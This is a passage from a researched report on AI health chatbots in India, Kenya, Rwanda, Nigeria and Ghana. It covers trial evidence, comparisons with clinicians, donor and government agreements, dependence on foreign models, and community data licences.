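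ASHAs generally trusted the chatbot, and several said they would believe it over their nurse-midwife. Its welcome messages mentioned a partnership with Rajasthan's health ministry, and one ASHA explained that "whatever the government says is correct". The ministry's mandate gave the chatbot acceptance, which is useful when the answer is right. For example, one ASHA showed two women the chatbot's explanation that the Antara injection doesn't cause infertility, and both came for the injection the next morning.

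That story is the closest the study comes to evidence of an effect on care, because the team didn't measure patients' health. Use was also very uneven, with one ASHA sending 555 of the 1,761 messages. Of all messages, 59 percent were follow-up questions that the chatbot suggested and ASHAs only had to tap. The chatbot therefore influenced which topics ASHAs learned about, as well as the answers they received.

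Even in Hindi, the service didn't fully match how its users speak. Sixteen of the 18 ASHAs the researchers interviewed also spoke Mewari, a regional language, and the software misheard audio questions partly because of regional dialects.

### PROMPTS in Kenya

PROMPTS is a much larger service that answers pregnant women and new mothers directly. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, developed it from a checklist that community health workers went through with women after birth. According to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*, Jacaranda turned the checklist into text messages, then revised them based on what mothers in focus groups said they had needed to know and what health providers thought important. Mothers helped choose the content, whereas ASHABot started with a training module and used health workers' questions to find the gaps.

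Jacaranda chose text messages because more than half of its users at the time had basic phones without internet access, as *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* explains. Women began replying with questions and were soon sending more than 1,000 messages a day. In 2019, Jacaranda added software that sorted messages by urgency and sent pre-written replies, according to IDRC, Canada's public funder of development research. In 2024, Jacaranda completed UlizaLlama, a Swahili health model adapted from Meta's Llama, with money from Google's foundation and IDRC.

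In NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), Jacaranda's director of technology, Jay Patel, says PROMPTS now gets 15,000 questions a day. PROMPTS serves patients of public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties and understands English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two. The software flags about 7 percent of messages as potentially urgent and sends them straight to a nurse. That is roughly 1,050 messages a day for a team of 18 nurses, or about 58 each if they all worked every day. The nurses also check the quality of the automated answers.

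The 7 percent figure measures workload, not accuracy. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asks in the same report whether anyone would notice if the system treated an urgent message as routine. To find out how often this happens, Jacaranda would have to give nurses a random sample of the messages that the software didn't flag and publish the share that were urgent. AI4D, a research programme that has featured PROMPTS, reports that 90 percent of high-risk cases now reach hospital care, but that figure may leave out cases the software never recognised.

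The best evidence on care comes from a randomised trial that Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*. They recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in eight counties. Staff invited women at half the facilities to join PROMPTS, while the other half carried on as usual. The researchers interviewed the women by phone late in pregnancy and seven to eight weeks after birth.

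| Outcome | Effect of offering PROMPTS |
|---|---|
| At least two postnatal visits, as Kenya recommends | +7.4 percentage points |
| At least one postnatal visit that covered the mother's own health | +4.8 percentage points |
| At least four antenatal visits, as Kenya recommends | +3.1 percentage points |
| Total number of antenatal visits | No significant difference |
| Birth in a health facility | No significant difference |
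| Seeking care for danger signs | No significant difference |

PROMPTS raised the share of women who received the recommended number of postnatal visits from roughly 41 to 48 percent, which is a worthwhile gain. But the trial found no clear effect on danger signs, which matters because getting women to hospital quickly in an emergency is one of the main arguments for the service. The women reported their own visits, and PROMPTS had repeatedly told one group which visits to make, which may have influenced their answers. The trial was also too small to show whether fewer mothers or babies died.

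The trial took place in 2021 and 2022, before UlizaLlama existed. It tested reminders, scheduled information and a helpdesk as a package, so its results don't isolate the effect of answering women's questions. It is good evidence that carefully prepared local messages can help women get routine care, but we can learn little from it about a language model that writes its own replies in Swahili.

Publicity for PROMPTS sometimes goes beyond the trial's findings. AI4D credits it with a 20 percent increase in attendance at prenatal check-ups, which the trial didn't find. The Mulago Foundation, a funder, instead reports a 20 percent increase in recommended postnatal visits on its page *Jacaranda Health*, which is close to the trial's relative increase of 18 percent.

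PROMPTS is now spreading to languages with much less text than Swahili. In March 2026, Jacaranda and eHealth Africa (2026) launched it in Hausa and English in Kano, northern Nigeria, aiming to reach 25,000 mothers. They say the content follows national clinical protocols. There is also a version for Twi speakers in Ghana. Patel says anyone who gave Kenyans nutrition advice meant for Nigerians would be "laughed out of the room". The new versions therefore need different content as well as a different language, and the Kenyan results can't show how well they work.

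### Comparing models with local clinicians

A health service might question the need for all this preparation if general models already give better answers than local clinicians. The strongest evidence that they do comes from Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. Local nurses kept 5,609 of the 7,143 questions and discarded the rest, for example because they lacked necessary details. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers, and so did five models.

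Experts then rated the answers to a sample of questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context. In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. Even the lowest-scoring model, Meditron-70B, which has extra medical training, outscored the clinicians.

The team ran 105 of the final comparisons entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output was unusable, but the other four models scored only 0.15 points lower than in English and still beat the clinicians. The English and Kinyarwanda scores came from different questions, so the size of the drop is approximate. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a separate paper on the same data, reports that the instructions to the models were in English even when the question and answer were in Kinyarwanda. The results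 are still some of the best evidence that large models can answer health questions well in a language with far less text than Hindi.

The models were also cheap, at $0.0035 per answer in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, compared with $5.43 for an answer from a general practitioner. Kinyarwanda cost more because the software splits its words into more tokens. Checking the answers is expensive. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, Rutunda and colleagues estimate that expert review would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their reviewers.

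Part of the models' lead may come from how experts rate written answers, since they seemed to prefer the models' long, structured replies to the clinicians' short ones. General practitioners scored 3.38 for not leaving out important information but 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material. A health worker treating a feverish child may need the short answer.

Community health workers also need answers they are allowed to use. In Rwanda, they must follow a national decision algorithm, which the government has built into a phone app, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the plan for a field study. A model could give excellent general advice that the algorithm does not permit. The plan also raises the opposite concern, that the algorithm's fixed questions may miss unusual illnesses.

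A study in Nigerian clinics suggests that ratings of written answers can mislead. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared health workers' treatment plans with and without help from a model. Academic reviewers preferred the plans made with the model's help, but doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement. The model's help led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries.

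In a similarly sobering Kenyan trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 private clinics. Half had a language model that checked their notes and advised them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the model, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

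The model improved the clinical officers' notes, and reviewers found no sign that it had harmed anyone. They examined 1,000 serious warnings and judged 92 percent safe or mostly safe and about 4 percent unsafe to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, and reviewers thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

All three studies used models that are now old, and newer models may do better. None compared the same model with and without an approved collection, so they can't show how much a collection adds. A trial could measure this by giving half of a group of health workers a general model and the other half the same model with national guidelines, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

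### Who controls the larger agreements

Governments, donors and AI companies have announced several larger projects since 2024. The amount of money involved is easier to find out than who will choose the content.

The WHO launched S.A.R.A.H., the Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health, in April 2024. This animated character discusses subjects such as smoking, diet and mental health in eight major international languages. The WHO runs it directly, so no national ministry approves the answers or controls the data. The WHO called it a prototype and asked for more research on the technology.

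Journalists soon found mistakes. Bloomberg reported that S.A.R.A.H. described an approved Alzheimer's drug as still in trials, because the underlying OpenAI model was trained on old data. *MIT Technology Review* reported that it gave made-up names and addresses for clinics in San Francisco. An organisation with an undisputed mandate can therefore still give false answers under its own name if the model can answer from its training data.

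Horizon1000 is a $50 million project by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics and the surrounding communities in Africa by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the tools should help health workers with diagnosis and health systems with allocating resources. The project's target is based on how many clinics have the tools, not how many patients get better. In their description, the partners do not specify who will choose the medical guidance or who will own the questions that health workers enter.

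allAfrica also describes an agreement that the foundation has signed with Rwanda's technology minister for an AI Scaling Hub, with up to $7.5 million over three years. This at least gives the government a formal role. But a hub that supports many projects will need separate rules on content and data for each.

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Rwandan government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding covering health, education and other public services. In health, Anthropic promised to support Rwanda's efforts to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Government developers also get training and access to Anthropic's Claude models. If those developers build the health tools themselves, the ministry can choose which documents the tools use as sources. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement who would own the resulting data or how anyone would measure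 the effect on patients. A memorandum of this kind usually states intentions more than enforceable duties.

Ghana's programme with the WHO and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is mainly about rules and skills. The partners launched it on 15 April 2026, according to UNDP's *Ghana and Japan Bolster National Resilience* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ghana launches WHO-UNDP programme on AI-driven health system resilience* describes its work on AI governance in health, staff training and early warning of climate-sensitive diseases. Japan is funding the programme. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports a Japanese contribution of about $1.5 million, but that sum covers three projects, including one on peacebuilding.

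All of this could affect later chatbots for Twi speakers, though none of it provides one. By October 2026, Ghana's health ministry and the Ghana Health Service were revising the national digital health strategy for 2023 to 2027 to include AI, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence* (2026). They could use the revision to require every health chatbot in public clinics to name the official who approves its content, record the date of each document and publish its error rates in Twi and other Ghanaian languages.

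Ethiopia is at an earlier stage. *WHO Explores AI-for-Health Partnership With Ethiopia's AI Institute* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the WHO has discussed a health partnership with the institute but had signed no agreement by 26 October 2026. So there are no terms on content, data or evaluation to examine. The Ethiopian Public Health Institute (EPHI) has signed its own memorandum with the AI institute. That memorandum could matter more to Amharic and Tigrinya speakers, because a national health body is better placed than the WHO to decide which Ethiopian guidance a chatbot should use.

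### Donors and foreign models

Critics can fairly say that these services replace one foreign dependence with another. PROMPTS has received money from Google's foundation, IDRC, the Mulago Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation. The Gates Foundation has promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. But its chief executive, Mark Suzman, says AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

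If a donor leaves, the partnership is likely to lose its nurses and stop making updates before it shuts down the chatbot, because software costs little to leave running. That would be the worst outcome for patients, who would still get answers in the ministry's name but with nobody checking them. A funding agreement could guard against this by requiring the partners to switch off automated answers when they can no longer pay staff to supervise them.

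A partnership that supplies its own sources can still depend on a foreign company's model. ASHABot runs on GPT-4, which OpenAI can change, reprice or withdraw. HelpMum, a Nigerian nonprofit, instead adapted Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 8B. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues report in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) that HelpMum trained its models on public material from the WHO, UNICEF and Nigeria's disease control agency, and on anonymised conversations from its chatbot.

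HelpMum can keep its model whatever Meta does next. But small models like this one did badly in the Hausa test described earlier, so the independent option may be less accurate. A model trained on documents is also harder to correct than a chatbot that looks them up. If Nigeria changes its vaccination schedule, HelpMum has to retrain the model and check that it no longer gives the old dates, whereas the owner of an approved collection can replace a page.

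An approved collection of documents can limit a ministry's dependence on a company or nonprofit, because the documents are separate from the model. A ministry that owns the documents, the translations, the local dictionary and a set of test questions can move to another company's model and check that the answers are still right. If the company or nonprofit owns all of these, the ministry has to start again when it switches.

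### Translated guidelines and mistaken ministries

Another objection is that a local collection may be only a translation of foreign advice. Much of HelpMum's training material came from international agencies, and many national guidelines adapt WHO recommendations. For some facts this isn't a problem. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, has the same warning signs in Kano and Geneva, so Nigeria gains nothing by writing its own list.

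Local writing matters most where advice depends on local details, such as which local foods contain iron, what people call an illness, which clinic is open at night and what treatment costs. A health service with a small budget could translate the shared medical facts and have its writers concentrate on these details. Jacaranda's focus groups and ASHABot's list of unanswered questions are cheap ways to find out what patients and health workers want to know.

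An approved collection also gives a ministry power over what patients are told. If its guidance is wrong, patients who use the chatbot won't see other sources that might reveal the mistake. The conflicting doses in ASHABot's documents were probably accidental, but a ministry could also deliberately leave out information about contraception for teenagers or play down an outbreak. On the open web, other sources might provide the missing information.

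When ASHABot couldn't answer an important question, ASHAs looked in their handbooks, searched online or asked a nurse-midwife or doctor. Refusing to answer is safer than inventing an answer, but it helps only people who can find the answer elsewhere. The service should therefore publish its documents and a regular list of the subjects it couldn't answer, so that doctors, journalists and patients' groups can see what is missing. Independent clinicians also need a way to challenge a document, as the project's doctors did with the doses in Rajasthan.

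### Community data licences

Some communities want control over their language data, because companies could otherwise use their recordings and translations to build products and sell them back. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shares its language data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires uses of the data to benefit Māori. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which researchers in South Africa designed with African languages in mind, lets people in developing countries use the data fairly freely but requires those in richer countries to share the benefits with the community that supplied it.

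A group of Twi-speaking midwives could release recorded explanations of danger signs in pregnancy under such a licence. A university in Kumasi could train a speech model on the recordings without paying, but an American company would have to offer something in return, such as money or free use of the finished model. This would give the midwives some of the bargaining power that large publishers have when they sell their archives to AI companies.

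The licences can cover the recordings but not the medical facts in them. A small community may struggle to prove that a company used its data or to pay for a lawsuit. Someone also has to decide who represents nine million Twi speakers. If the terms deter developers, their models may get no better at Twi. A licence also doesn't make the content accurate, so a clinician would still have to check the midwives' explanations.

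Patients' questions need separate protection. One ASHA didn't ask ASHABot about domestic violence because she feared someone could trace the question back to her and that the woman's family would suffer. Another typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced her to the chatbot was writing the replies. A community licence can't settle these worries, because a community has no right to give away one woman's medical history. The health service has to tell people, in the language in which they ask, who can read their messages, how long it keeps them and whether it will use them to train a model.
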